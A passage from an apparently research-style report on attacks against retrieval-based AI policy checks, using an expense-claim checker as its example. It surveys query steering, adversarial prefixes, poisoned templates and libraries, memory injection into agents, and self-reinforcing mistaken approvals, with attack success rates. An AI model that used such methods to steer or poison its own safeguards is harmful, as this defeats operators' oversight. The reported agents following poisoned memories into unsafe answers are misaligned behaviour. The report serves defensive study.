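The submission determines which precedents the search returns, and the deciding model also reads it directly. A sender who surrounds the word "public" with favorable details may retrieve more lenient precedents, but the model can still find that word. A sender who removed the word would be concealing information rather than steering the search.

Added text can dilute a fact without deleting it. Suppose, as a crude model, that a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors and that added words don't change the vectors of the others. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the approval ranks first once the second number falls below half of the first. Starting from the short claim at (0.70, 0.71), the sender would need to add harmless text at (1, 0) amounting to about 72% of the claim's length. Anyone reading the longer claim could still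 see that the hospital is public. Real embedding models interpret words in context, so the 72% figure has no practical meaning.

In CaseLaw, no model reads the post after the search, so a large enough change in the retrieved cases changes the verdict directly. But before the search, NoteCap selects the passages that seem most relevant to a possible violation, which may discard much of the padding. To influence CaseLaw, a sender would have to affect those passages or NoteCap's description of the claim, topic and type of expression. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a sender can do this.

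Researchers also need a rule for when an edited text still counts as the same task. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), which edits the examples but not the query, requires every edited example to have the correct label for its new text. For instance, if an edit reverses the sentiment of a sentence, the label must change too. Steering needs a stricter rule, under which the policy must still forbid the edited request.

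### What different levels of access allow

An employee with no special access can still imitate past approvals. They may remember how they described earlier gifts and which claims the company paid, and those claims may now be precedents in the library. This gives them a rough idea of what wording to use, but they can't measure whether a new wording is more similar to those precedents.

A sender learns a little from each verdict. An employee whose claim is refused can change one part of it, resubmit it and keep the change if the claim passes. The sender learns less from a refusal than from an approval, because a wording that almost passed gets the same verdict as one that had no chance. None of the experiments below measures how many attempts a sender would need if they saw only verdicts.

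A visible risk score would help a sender much more, because it would reveal small improvements. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a model's scores for the possible labels to choose edits, without access to its internal workings. With eight examples in the input, their edits changed 97.72% of the answers that LLaMA-7B had previously got right on a topic-classification test. They edited the examples, which they had chosen at random, and left the item being classified unchanged. The result shows how useful scores can be to an attacker, but it does not measure how well an attacker can steer retrieval. Class-RAG computes a risk score for every prompt, and an operator who displayed it would give senders the same kind of feedback.

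A sender who knows which embedding model the check uses and can run a copy can compare wordings privately. Chen et al. and Lu et al. both name the models they used. The sender still needs texts to compare with, although their own approved and refused claims could serve as a small sample. For CaseLaw, they would also need NoteCap or a good imitation.

A sender who has the embedding model's weights can calculate gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would move its embedding. This makes finding a suitable wording far more efficient than trial and error. A sender who also has the full library of precedents can compute the entire ranking before submitting anything and see whether another refusal would replace the one they pushed down.

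Researchers often call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The labels usually describe access to the models and can leave out other requirements. For example, Tran and colleagues classify one attack as black-box even though the attacker can add documents to the library.

### A few added words before a question

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured steering retrieval most directly in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*. Without changing the stored passages, they added a short prefix to a factual question so that the search would return a chosen wrong passage instead of the correct one. The attacker needed the embedding model's gradients and the text of both passages, but not the rest of the collection.

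For one of the four embedding models, they looked for a prefix that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$s(w,\text{target passage})-\lambda\,s(w,\text{original passage})$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the attack favors moving away from the original passage. For the other models, Hu and colleagues used a distance-based version. In a policy check, the target would be a lenient precedent and the original passage a strict one.

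Hu and colleagues took 1,000 entries from each of four collections and kept only the questions for which the search had originally found the correct passage. They used prefixes of five tokens (words or parts of words) for three models and ten for SFR-Embedding-Mistral. The table shows how often the target passage reached the first ten results.

| Collection | GPT-J-6B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
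|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film professionals | 88.6% | 41.6% | 45.7% | 22.5% |
| Basketball players | 59.6% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 28.9% |
| Books | 63.8% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 19.8% |
| Nobel laureates | 77.9% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 71.6% |

The last column, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, is the most relevant to current checks because that model was built for embedding text. The other three are general language models whose internal states Hu and colleagues averaged to obtain embeddings. Without a prefix, SFR-Embedding-Mistral found the correct passage for 96.9% to 100% of the questions. It resisted the attack better on three collections but not on the Nobel laureates, where its original accuracy was 100%. Accurate search on ordinary questions therefore did not guarantee resistance to crafted ones.

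Moving a text away from one passage does not necessarily bring it closer to another, and pushing too hard against the original passage weakened the attack. With Mistral-7B and the film collection, the target reached the first ten results in 51.5% of cases at λ = 0.5, but only 20.7% at λ = 2.

These results are for the retrieved items. Hu and colleagues tested the models' answers separately, in an experiment on the occupations of 300 celebrities that involved no search, and found that prefixes could lead models to wrong answers. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information blocked some prefixes. When they optimised the prefixes with that instruction in place, the attack remained about as successful on GPT-J-6B and Qwen-7B but became much less successful on Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues illustrate how a prefix can lead to a wrong passage and then a wrong answer, but their success rates do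 not measure how often this full sequence occurs.

The added prefix may also have changed the meaning of some questions. In one printed example, the prefix is another Nobel laureate's name, and the search returns the passage about that laureate. A person might reasonably find the combined text ambiguous. Other printed prefixes are strings of unrelated fragments, which would look odd on an expense claim. The success rates don't measure whether a reader would still understand the same request.

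A submission to a policy check could need to shift the search less than the inputs Hu and colleagues used. They had to retrieve a passage about a different person or book, whereas an approved gift to a private hospital already closely resembles a claim for a gift to a public one. But the number of competing cases makes the sender's task harder. A question about one laureate has one correct passage to displace, while a claim may have dozens of relevant refusals behind the nearest one, so pushing one down the ranking may just bring up the next.

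### A template from a third party

Someone other than the submitter can write the text that steers a search. *AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) examines instructional prompts, the reusable templates that people copy from websites and add to their own questions. An attacker publishes a helpful-looking template and plants five documents that match its wording. The attack is designed so that the system gives the attacker's preferred answer when a user combines the template with a question on the chosen topic, but answers other questions normally.

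An expense checker could face a similar problem if a gift supplier printed suggested wording for claims on its invoices. Employees might copy the wording in good faith, and the supplier would benefit if the claims passed more often. To reproduce the attack that Chaturvedi and colleagues tested, the supplier would also need a way to add documents to the company's library.

The researchers counted a success when the system gave the intended answer. After they adjusted the template and documents to work together, the success rate rose from 71.42% to 95.23% on a medical collection, from 41.20% to 91.66% on Amazon product questions, and from 71.40% to 93.64% on films. Many of the published percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some of the test sets were small.

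The main results do not report retrieval separately from the final answer, or the template's effect separately from that of the planted documents. Given the high success rates, the search probably often returned the planted documents, but the results do not show how much the template would change the ranking in a library without them. The attack combines steering with poisoning, so its success rate does not estimate how often a sender who controls only the wording would succeed.

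A steering text can look ordinary. The medical template that Chaturvedi and colleagues print reads like advice on finding affordable treatment. It also withstood some editing. The success rate on the medical collection was 83.33% with one word randomly changed and 76.29% with five. The researchers measured fluency automatically and did not ask people whether the templates seemed suspicious.

Chaturvedi and colleagues chose templates partly because attackers often cannot alter another user's question. That limitation hardly matters for a policy check, because the sender writes the submission.

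### Altered inputs and retrieved examples

Retrieval can also make a model more robust to altered inputs, a finding that *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* credits to *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024). That finding concerns the model's final prediction and does not establish whether the altered inputs led the search to different examples. If a misspelled claim still retrieves the right refusals, those refusals could help the model recognise what the claim asks for. A steered claim is meant to avoid retrieving them, so retrieval might protect against an attack on the deciding model but fail against an attack on the search.

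A limited search of preprints found no later study that repeats the test with inputs crafted to change which examples are retrieved. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* keeps the query fixed and varies the examples, as Wang and colleagues did in 2023, so neither study tests what a sender can achieve by rewording a submission.

### Class-RAG and random obfuscation

Chen and colleagues tested a complete retrieval-based check by applying eight automatic edits to their test prompts. The edits changed capitalisation, added punctuation, stray text or spaces, merged or split words, introduced typos, and replaced letters with similar-looking characters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model to classify prompts without retrieved examples.

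The scores below are AUPRC, introduced in the previous section, where 1 is perfect. The familiar prompts resemble the training data more closely than the unfamiliar ones. Each cell gives the score without retrieval, then Class-RAG's score.

| Edit | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Stray text | 0.877 / 0.920 | 0.886 / 0.889 |
| Merged words | 0.905 / 0.927 | 0.917 / 0.895 |
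| Split words | 0.881 / 0.910 | 0.894 / 0.874 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 / 0.877 | 0.825 / 0.839 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.697 / 0.805 | 0.709 / 0.780 |
| Published average, including unedited prompts and all eight edits | 0.908 / 0.938 | 0.915 / 0.920 |

The three edits not shown in the table had almost no effect, with scores of at least 0.999. Excluding the unedited prompts, the averages are 0.896 and 0.930 for familiar prompts, and 0.904 and 0.910 for unfamiliar ones.

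Retrieval clearly helped with familiar prompts, but the evidence for unfamiliar ones is weak. The small gain there depends on the edit with similar-looking characters. Over the other seven edits, the model without retrieval averages slightly higher, 0.932 against 0.928. The gain also depends on the embedding model. When Chen and colleagues replaced their usual one with WPIE, Class-RAG's average on unfamiliar prompts fell to 0.901, below the 0.915 of the model without retrieval.

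The effect was larger on the image prompts in I2P++. With the enlarged library, Class-RAG scored 0.791 on unedited prompts, 0.549 with similar-looking characters and 0.318 with added punctuation. Writing the prompts in capitals raised the score to 0.843. The punctuation may have lowered the score by keeping the search from finding the helpful new examples. It may also have made the prompts harder for the classifier to read, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes. The model without retrieval scored only 0.165 on unedited prompts and 0.114 with punctuation.

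None of these edits was aimed at a lenient precedent. The software changed each prompt without considering the library or the verdict, much as a careless typist might. An adaptive sender would try several wordings, observe what happens and keep the best one. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one of 50 attempts would pass about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may never pass and a sender who learns from refusals may succeed more often. Still, the average result of random edits is a poor guide to how well a determined sender's best wording would work.

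Experiments by Hu and colleagues show that relying on weak attacks can lead testers to greatly underestimate how easily a search can be manipulated. They adapted two older methods for manipulating language models to their retrieval task. On Mistral-7B, neither method brought the target passage into the first ten results more than 7.3% of the time on any collection, while their own method did so between 29.6% and 58.8% of the time on the same collections.

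### Resubmitting without changing a word

A sender may not need to reword a submission if the check processes the same text differently each time. If a general language model writes the digest that CaseLaw uses for its search, the digest may differ slightly between runs. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had three general models and NoteCap each process 5,000 posts five times, then checked whether the set of five nearest cases stayed the same.

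| Model that wrote the digest | Safe posts with a change in the top five | Unsafe posts with a change in the top five | Unsafe posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.6% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.8% | 12.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.6% | 7.6% | 92.8% |
| NoteCap | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% |

Lu and colleagues ran this test to assess stability, not security, so applying it to resubmission is an inference. If an expense checker used one of the general models in this way, an employee could resubmit a refused claim word for word, and the checker would sometimes retrieve different precedents. If the first vote had been close, the second might approve the claim.

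The percentages count a post if any of its five runs produced a different set of cases, so the chance of a change between one submission and the next is lower. A change may also involve only one of the five cases, and it may replace a lenient case with a strict one, so not every change would help a submission pass.

The percentages also don't set an upper limit on changed verdicts, because the vote used up to 16 cases, and those ranked sixth to sixteenth could change while the top five stayed the same. The share of unsafe posts that the system caught varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points or less, but it could stay steady even if some posts gained approval while others lost it. Lu and colleagues do not report how many individual verdicts changed.

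NoteCap's stable results would remove the benefit of resubmitting an identical post, at least for the top five cases, but they do not show that the results stay the same when a sender changes the wording. Stability could even help a patient sender learn, because if the same text always gets the same verdict, a different verdict after an edit must come from the edit or from a change in the library.

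## How lenient material gets into the library

A sender who can only reword a claim is limited to the precedents already in the library. Getting the claim approved becomes much easier if the library gains an approval that closely matches it. Someone with access to the library may plant one. If the system saves its own decisions, an ordinary user may also be able to add one through a submission. Such a system may also save an honest mistake and then use it to support the next approval.

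### What a planted item has to achieve

A planted item has no effect unless the search returns it and it then changes the verdict. As before, *w* is the submission, *D* the library, *R* the search and *P* the operator's instructions, while *F* is the model or vote that decides. For a claim that the check would otherwise refuse, a planted item *p* must satisfy

$$p\in R(w,D\cup\{p\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\big(w,\,R(w,D\cup\{p\}),\,P\big)=\text{approve}$$

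An attack's success rate is the share of claims for which the search returns the item, multiplied by the share of those claims that then pass. If the search returned it for 80% of claims and half of those passed, the attack would succeed 40% of the time.

This line of research begins with *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which attacked systems that answer factual questions. The attacker picked a question and a wrong answer, then added five texts for that question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean passages. The system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions. This figure counts final answers, so it reflects both whether the planted texts were retrieved and whether they led the system to the wrong answer. The result also shows that a large collection offers little protection by itself, because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question.

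Someone attacking a policy check can write both the planted case and the later claim, so the two can match almost perfectly, whereas someone attacking a question-answering system has to guess how other people will phrase their questions.

The design of the check determines what a planted item must do after retrieval. In CaseLaw, a planted approval counts as a vote as soon as it reaches its similarity threshold, and its text does not have to be persuasive. The number of votes an attacker needs depends on the strict cases nearby. In Class-RAG, a planted safe example can take one of the two places for safe examples but cannot push out an unsafe one. In a search over rules, a planted rule can add a false permission and may also displace the rule that forbids the request.

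In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that support the correct answer. They checked 50 questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the first five passages were relevant. For those questions, five planted texts easily outnumber the relevant passages.

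CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, adds a single text per question. Part of the text repeats the question so that the search will return it, and the rest presents the correct answer as out of date. The attacker must be able to add a text and must know the correct answer, but needs no access to the existing texts, the model or the inner workings of the search. The researchers report that CorruptRAG succeeds more often than earlier attacks. A second version uses a language model to rewrite the planted text so that it also affects related questions.

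Claiming to provide newer information could work well against a policy check, because policies do change. If a model retrieves a ban on gifts to officials and a note that the ban has lapsed, the text alone doesn't establish which one is valid. If the check instead used a vote among labelled cases, only the note's label would count, and its argument would have no effect.

When a text openly states a false claim, a filter can detect that it contradicts the passages around it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the claim between two passages. In the paper's example, the question is which country won the 2018 World Cup. One planted passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other says that the same team won both competitions. Neither passage says that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model that reads both may conclude that it did.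 The attack also adds short endings that make the passages seem more authoritative.

When attackers planted two passages per question and the system retrieved ten, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer to 88.0% of questions from one collection and 90.3% from another. When a filter screened the first collection's results for unusual patterns in the model's attention, the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with at most 16.7% for older attacks. Larger models were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at combining the two passages, so an operator cannot expect a more capable model to solve this problem.

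These results assume a patient attacker. InceptionRAG tests its wording against the live system and may use up to 25 trial queries on a single difficult question, which an operator could notice. The attack also needs a model that reads the passages together, because a vote among them would not combine their contents. In an expense library, one entry might describe a hospital trust as a commercial partner, and another might say that gifts to commercial partners need no review. A language model could combine the two into an approval, while a compliance officer who read them one at a time might accept both.

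Researchers often justify assuming that attackers have write access by pointing to libraries that draw on Wikipedia, Reddit or other sites that anyone can edit. A company's store of past decisions is usually closed, so planting lenient material in it requires an insider, a compromised data feed or a software flaw.

### One planted rule at the checkpoint

The military checkpoint is the closest published test of planting entries in a library of policy rules. Solanki and colleagues wanted a planted rule to appear in the search results for almost any command, without knowing what the operator would type, so they aimed it at the average of the embeddings of the commands they expected. A rule there acts as a deliberately built hub. To get close to that average, they filled each planted rule with words common to all types of mission, such as the names of machines and gates. They also included an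 instruction for every machine to gather at a single gate.

In a test of 20 commands on the library of 60 genuine rules, a single planted rule was among the three rules retrieved for 17 commands (85%).

The planted and genuine rules had similar scores. For the command to secure all the gates, the planted rule ranked first with a similarity of 0.844, ahead of the genuine rule requiring a machine at every gate, at 0.832. For a command about an unknown vehicle, it ranked third at 0.831, behind two genuine rules at 0.852 and 0.839. In the first case, the model would have received both the false rule and the genuine rule that contradicts it, so getting a planted rule into the input does not necessarily keep the right rule out.

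With more planted rules, the genuine ones disappear from the results for most commands. At five planted rules, or 7.7% of the enlarged library, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were planted, and adding more made little difference. That left an average of 0.35 genuine rules per command, so at most 35% of commands can have retrieved any, and the model received only planted rules for at least 65%.

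All these numbers measure contaminated inputs rather than wrong orders to the machines. The success rate is the 85% multiplied by the share of contaminated inputs that lead to wrong orders, which is unknown.

Apart from the attacker's access, several features of the test may make the attack look easier than it would be elsewhere. The library was small, and all the rules concerned the same few gates and machines. In a library of 40,000 cases, a planted item written to suit every claim would have to rank above the cases closest to each one, and some of those would probably be very close. Solanki and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated the centre from the same 20 commands they used for testing. If they did, the result would somewhat overstate how well the attack works.

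They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the exact command could do better. An employee who plants a case to support a particular claim doesn't need to aim at the centre of all claims. The planted rules' mixed vocabulary made them widely retrievable but also detectable, and the paper's detector, CLD-KB, relies on it.

### Records that ordinary users create

Many AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) save records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. A policy check that saves its own decisions works in much the same way. Anyone who can use such a system can influence what it saves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot makes an agent better at long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

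An early attack on agent memory, AgentPoison (2024), still required write access. The attacker plants records that pair a trigger with a harmful output, and later queries that contain the trigger retrieve them. *SMSR* (2026), a study of defences, reports an end-to-end success rate of 62.6% for AgentPoison. Critics object that attackers rarely have write access and cannot insert a trigger into other people's queries. In a policy check, the attacker writes the submission and can include the trigger, so only the objection about write access applies.

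Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker does not need write access. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory and that the agent retrieves records whose queries resemble the new one. User feedback determines whether the agent saves a record. The attacker wants a later question about one thing, such as patient A's prescriptions, to produce an answer about another, such as patient B's.

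The attacker asks ordinary questions about patient A but adds a plausible reason for looking under patient B. The agent follows the suggestion and saves the question along with its own reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter additions. Eventually, the saved question looks like one any user might ask, but the saved reasoning still replaces patient A with patient B. When someone else asks about patient A, the search returns this record as an example, and the agent tends to make the same replacement.

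Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, they got harmful records into the memory 98.2% of the time and made the agent follow the harmful reasoning 76.8% of the time, so a record can enter the memory without changing what the agent later does.

MemoryGraft, an attack that Srivastava and He published in 2025, also exploits the retrieval of past experience. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites it in connection with attackers who disguise harmful experiences as valuable successes. In an expense library, the equivalent would be a forbidden payment recorded as a model of good practice.

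#### How much existing records protect

MINJA's high success rates may partly reflect favourable test conditions. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent. They tested it first with an empty memory, so the attacker's records had no competition, and then with six legitimate records already in place, two of them about the targeted patient.

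| Model | Memory at the start | Harmful record injected | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six legitimate records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six legitimate records | 99.95% | 0% |

The attack seems to have failed for a different reason with each model. With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records crowded the harmful ones out of the search results. With Llama, injection almost always succeeded, but the model followed the correct examples instead.

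The experiment covers only one pair of patients and ranks records by edit distance (how many characters differ) rather than by embeddings. The figures 6.67% and 26.67% equal one and four out of 15, so they may come from very few trials. Still, *SMSR* also reports that legitimate memories dilute this kind of attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises a separate doubt about an earlier attack, which works only if the agent saves the same harmful content hundreds of times, so a system that removes duplicates would stop it.

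Dilution may protect a policy check less than it protected the health-records agent. The legitimate health records showed the correct way to handle the patient the attacker had targeted, so retrieving them countered the attack. In the expense library, the legitimate records closest to a claim for a gift to a public hospital may be approved gifts to private hospitals, and retrieving those would help the attacker. A good supply of strict precedents close to the forbidden claim would give better protection.

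#### Truthful claims that prepare the ground

The sender of an expense claim faces an obstacle that MINJA's attacker does not, because the check labels each saved case with its own verdict. A forbidden claim can therefore become a lenient precedent only after the check has wrongly approved it.

An employee can get around this by using permitted claims. Suppose they plan to claim for a gift to a public hospital. Over several months, they claim for real gifts to private clinics, describing each one in the words they intend to use later. Each claim is true and deserves approval, and each approval adds a lenient precedent worded like the planned claim. The employee needs no write access and never has to lie. This scenario is an inference, since MINJA's tests used misleading explanations rather than truthful records.

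*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that truthful records can mislead a model in this way. It tested how six recent models turn past experiences into memory and then act on it. In one set of tests, every experience was authentic and successful, but the history no longer made clear when the lesson applied. The results included only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with a clean one. On multiple-choice questions, the altered history led to the wrong choice in 46.9% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and in 71.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the least resistant.

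The models erred mainly on questions to which the old lesson did not apply. With the altered history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly for 99.4% of questions within the lesson's scope but only 26.7% of those outside it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% and 52.0%, respectively. A model would make the same kind of error if it extended an approval for private clinics to public hospitals.

Pan and colleagues designed their scenarios to contrast right and wrong behaviour, so the percentages measure how susceptible models are, not how often such errors happen in practice. Their agents also condensed the experiences into general lessons before using them. A library that keeps each case in full gives the deciding model more detail about the original circumstances, if a model reads the cases at all.

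### How one mistaken approval supports the next

A library can become more lenient without an attacker. Suppose the expense checker follows the majority of the five most similar cases. It saves every claim it pays but returns refused claims to the employee without saving them. For a gift to a public hospital, the five nearest cases are, in order, a refusal, an approval, a refusal, an approval and a refusal. Compliance staff entered the refusals when they set up the library, and the approvals are correct decisions about private hospitals. Because three of the five cases are refusals, the checker refuses the claim.

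One month, a manager overrides the check by mistake and pays such a claim, and the system saves it as an approval. The next claim is almost identical, so the mistaken approval ranks first and pushes the refusal in fifth place out of the results. The vote is now three to two for paying, and the system saves that decision as well.

| Mistaken approvals saved | Approvals among the five nearest | Refusals among the five nearest | Verdict on the next claim |
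|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Approve |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Approve |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Approve |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Approve |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Approve |

Once the library holds five of these approvals, the search no longer returns any of the three refusals, although they are all still stored. A manager who looks at the retrieved cases would see a consistent practice of paying such claims, but that practice stems from one mistake.

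The loop also multiplies the cost of rare errors. Suppose one such claim arrives every month, and a manager wrongly overrides a refusal 1% of the time. If the system did not learn from its decisions, the company could expect 0.12 wrong payments in a year. With the loop, every claim after the first mistake is also paid, so the *i*-th claim escapes only if no mistake has occurred up to that point. The expected number of wrong payments becomes

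$$\sum_{i=1}^{12}\left(1-0.99^{\,i}\right)\approx 0.75$$

This is about six times as many. For an error rate ε and *n* claims, the sum is close to ε*n*(*n* + 1)/2 as long as ε*n* is small. Doubling the number of claims therefore roughly quadruples the expected number of wrong payments, unless somebody corrects the library.

The outcome depends heavily on what the system saves. If it also saved refusals, and already had three correct ones for this kind of claim, a later mistaken approval would be outvoted four to one. Correct and mistaken decisions can both reinforce themselves, so it matters which come first.

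Human review may not break the loop. Suppose the expense checker applied CaseLaw's 95% audit rule to a batch of 1,000 decisions, of which 20 concern gifts to public hospitals. If it gets only those 20 wrong, 98% of the batch is correct. An auditor who checks 100 decisions at random will find about two of the errors on average, and the batch will fail the audit less than 2% of the time. Even if the auditor corrects the errors in the sample, about 18 mistaken approvals will enter the library. An overall accuracy target is a poor check on rare claims, where a few precedents can determine the result.

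This happens because a saved payment shows that the company paid a claim, but using it as a precedent treats it as evidence that the policy permits such payments. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for agents in general: permission to store something does not give it the authority to influence later decisions. The paper also notes that harmless records can become unsafe when a system reuses them beyond the conditions in which they were valid.

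#### Memories that make violations look normal

Xie and colleagues built the MemEvoBench benchmark to study how misleading memories change an agent's behaviour over several rounds. Its main part contains 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance, transport and privacy. For each question, the agent receives a mixture of correct and misleading memories. The system then saves the agent's answer as a new memory, and the agent faces a related question in the next round.

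The misleading memories are mostly accurate but leave out something important. In one privacy example, a user has often given their address to delivery services without trouble and asks whether to give it to a stranger who is buying a laptop. The unsafe answer treats the two situations as alike.

Xie and colleagues call one pattern in the unsafe answers "normalized violations". If the memories described a risky practice as common, such as driving in the emergency lane during rush hour, the agent treated it as acceptable. In another pattern, the memories recorded only the successful outcomes of a risky choice, and the agent underestimated the danger. A library that saves paid claims and discards refused ones would have a similar bias.

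In some tests, simulated users also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in the third round for three models that Xie and colleagues tested both with and without memory.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.8% | 79.6% | 84.4% |
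| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 55.0% | 80.0% |

Comparisons within a round are more reliable than comparisons between rounds, because each round has different questions. Even without memory, Qwen3-32B gave more unsafe answers in the second round (71.7%) than in the first (50.5%), so some rounds were harder.

The results only partly support the feedback loop. Misleading memories made these models less safe, and biased feedback made them worse still, but saving the agent's own answers did not by itself cause a steady decline in safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unsafe answers fell from 67% in the first round to 55% in the third without the feedback, and rose from 66% to 80% with it. An expense checker would receive this kind of feedback if employees contested refusals but never complained about wrongful payments.

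Memory made little difference in the benchmark's other part, where agents carried out tasks with tools. Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 89.2% of third-round tasks both with and without memory. Xie and colleagues planted the misleading memories themselves, so the benchmark measures how models respond to a biased memory, not how often one develops.

*MemForm* adds evidence on what happens when a system keeps only some of its experiences. On questions where a skewed selection could mislead the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly 28.8% of the time when its memories were formed from that selection and 96.2% of the time when they were formed from all the available experiences. Every experience was authentic in both cases. The full set was more balanced but also contained more information, so Pan and colleagues treat this comparison as supplementary.

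#### What happens as harmless records pile up

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent becomes less safe simply by accumulating ordinary records, without an attacker or planted errors. Counting violations over time would not answer this, because the work itself may change. In a test on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, violations accumulated as the company approached collapse, both for an email agent with memory and for one without.

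They therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the amount of memory. They gave an agent the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and asked the same 40 questions at each stage without saving the answers. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record.

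The rate of such violations usually rose as memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old records. A design that used mainly recent records stayed at about 10% to 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions left the upward trend largely in place, which suggests the accumulated content was the main cause.

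The violations were mostly leaks of private information, outdated facts and unauthorised commitments, not wrongful approvals. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents fail in normal use. On randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but also rose.

As with precedent search, a larger store gives a broad similarity search more chances to find a record that resembles the new question but comes from a situation where different rules applied. In one example, an agent had a summary that listed severance payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When another employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

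Favouring recent records would help a policy check avoid precedents from an older policy, but it would do nothing to stop the loop in the expense example, where the mistaken approvals are the newest cases in the library.

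## How retrieved precedents change the verdict

A forbidden request needs more than a lenient precedent in the search results to get through. For the employee who claims for a gift to a public hospital, the precedent must also lead the check to approve the claim. The claim must then pass any later steps the company takes, such as a manager's review before payment.

### Three factors in a bypass

For a forbidden submission, let *R* be the event that the search returns lenient precedents, *V* the event that the check approves, and *N* the event that no later check stops the approval. The chance of a bypass through the precedents is

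$$P(\text{bypass})=P(R)\times P(V\mid R)\times P(N\mid R,V)$$

Suppose the search returns lenient precedents for 60% of forbidden claims, the checker approves 30% of those, and a manager fails to catch half of those approvals. The chance of a bypass is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%. Some forbidden claims would pass without any lenient precedents, so the effect of an attack is only the increase in approvals.

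Each factor depends on the ones before it. A manager who usually spots half of all wrongful payments may spot fewer of those that fooled the checker, especially if the screen also shows the retrieved approvals. For the same reason, multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by a verdict rate from another doesn't give a bypass rate unless the second study started from the cases in which the first attack succeeded.

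The last factor is what the operator builds around the check. Chen and colleagues say Class-RAG should not be the sole or final arbiter of a moderation decision. CaseLaw sends a post to a human only if no retrieved case qualifies to vote, or if the leading labels tie on both votes and average similarity. Lu and colleagues saw no such ties in their evaluation. A clear vote for the wrong label therefore gets no human review unless the operator adds another check.

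### Counting votes

The second factor is easiest to calculate when the check decides by a vote. Suppose the expense checker retrieves 16 cases for the public-hospital claim, 11 refusals and five approvals. Each time a new wording replaces one of the retrieved refusals with an approval, the margin shrinks by two.

| Refusals replaced by approvals | Refusals | Approvals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
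| 0 | 11 | 5 | Refuse |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Refuse |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | Refuse |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | Approve |

Replacing retrieved refusals with approvals can change the verdict only if the approvals at least tie the vote. If two refusals are replaced, the claim still fails, and if four are replaced, it always passes. Replacing three produces a tie, so the verdict depends on the tie-break rule. CaseLaw breaks ties by average similarity, which may well favour the approvals if the sender has copied their wording.

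A vote among more cases can be harder to overturn, provided the library holds enough relevant refusals to fill the extra places. Retrieving more cases also helped with ordinary posts in CaseLaw. When Lu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved cases from four to 16, the share of posts labelled safe that were in fact safe rose from 77% to 85%, and it reached 87% with 24 cases.

#### More than two labels

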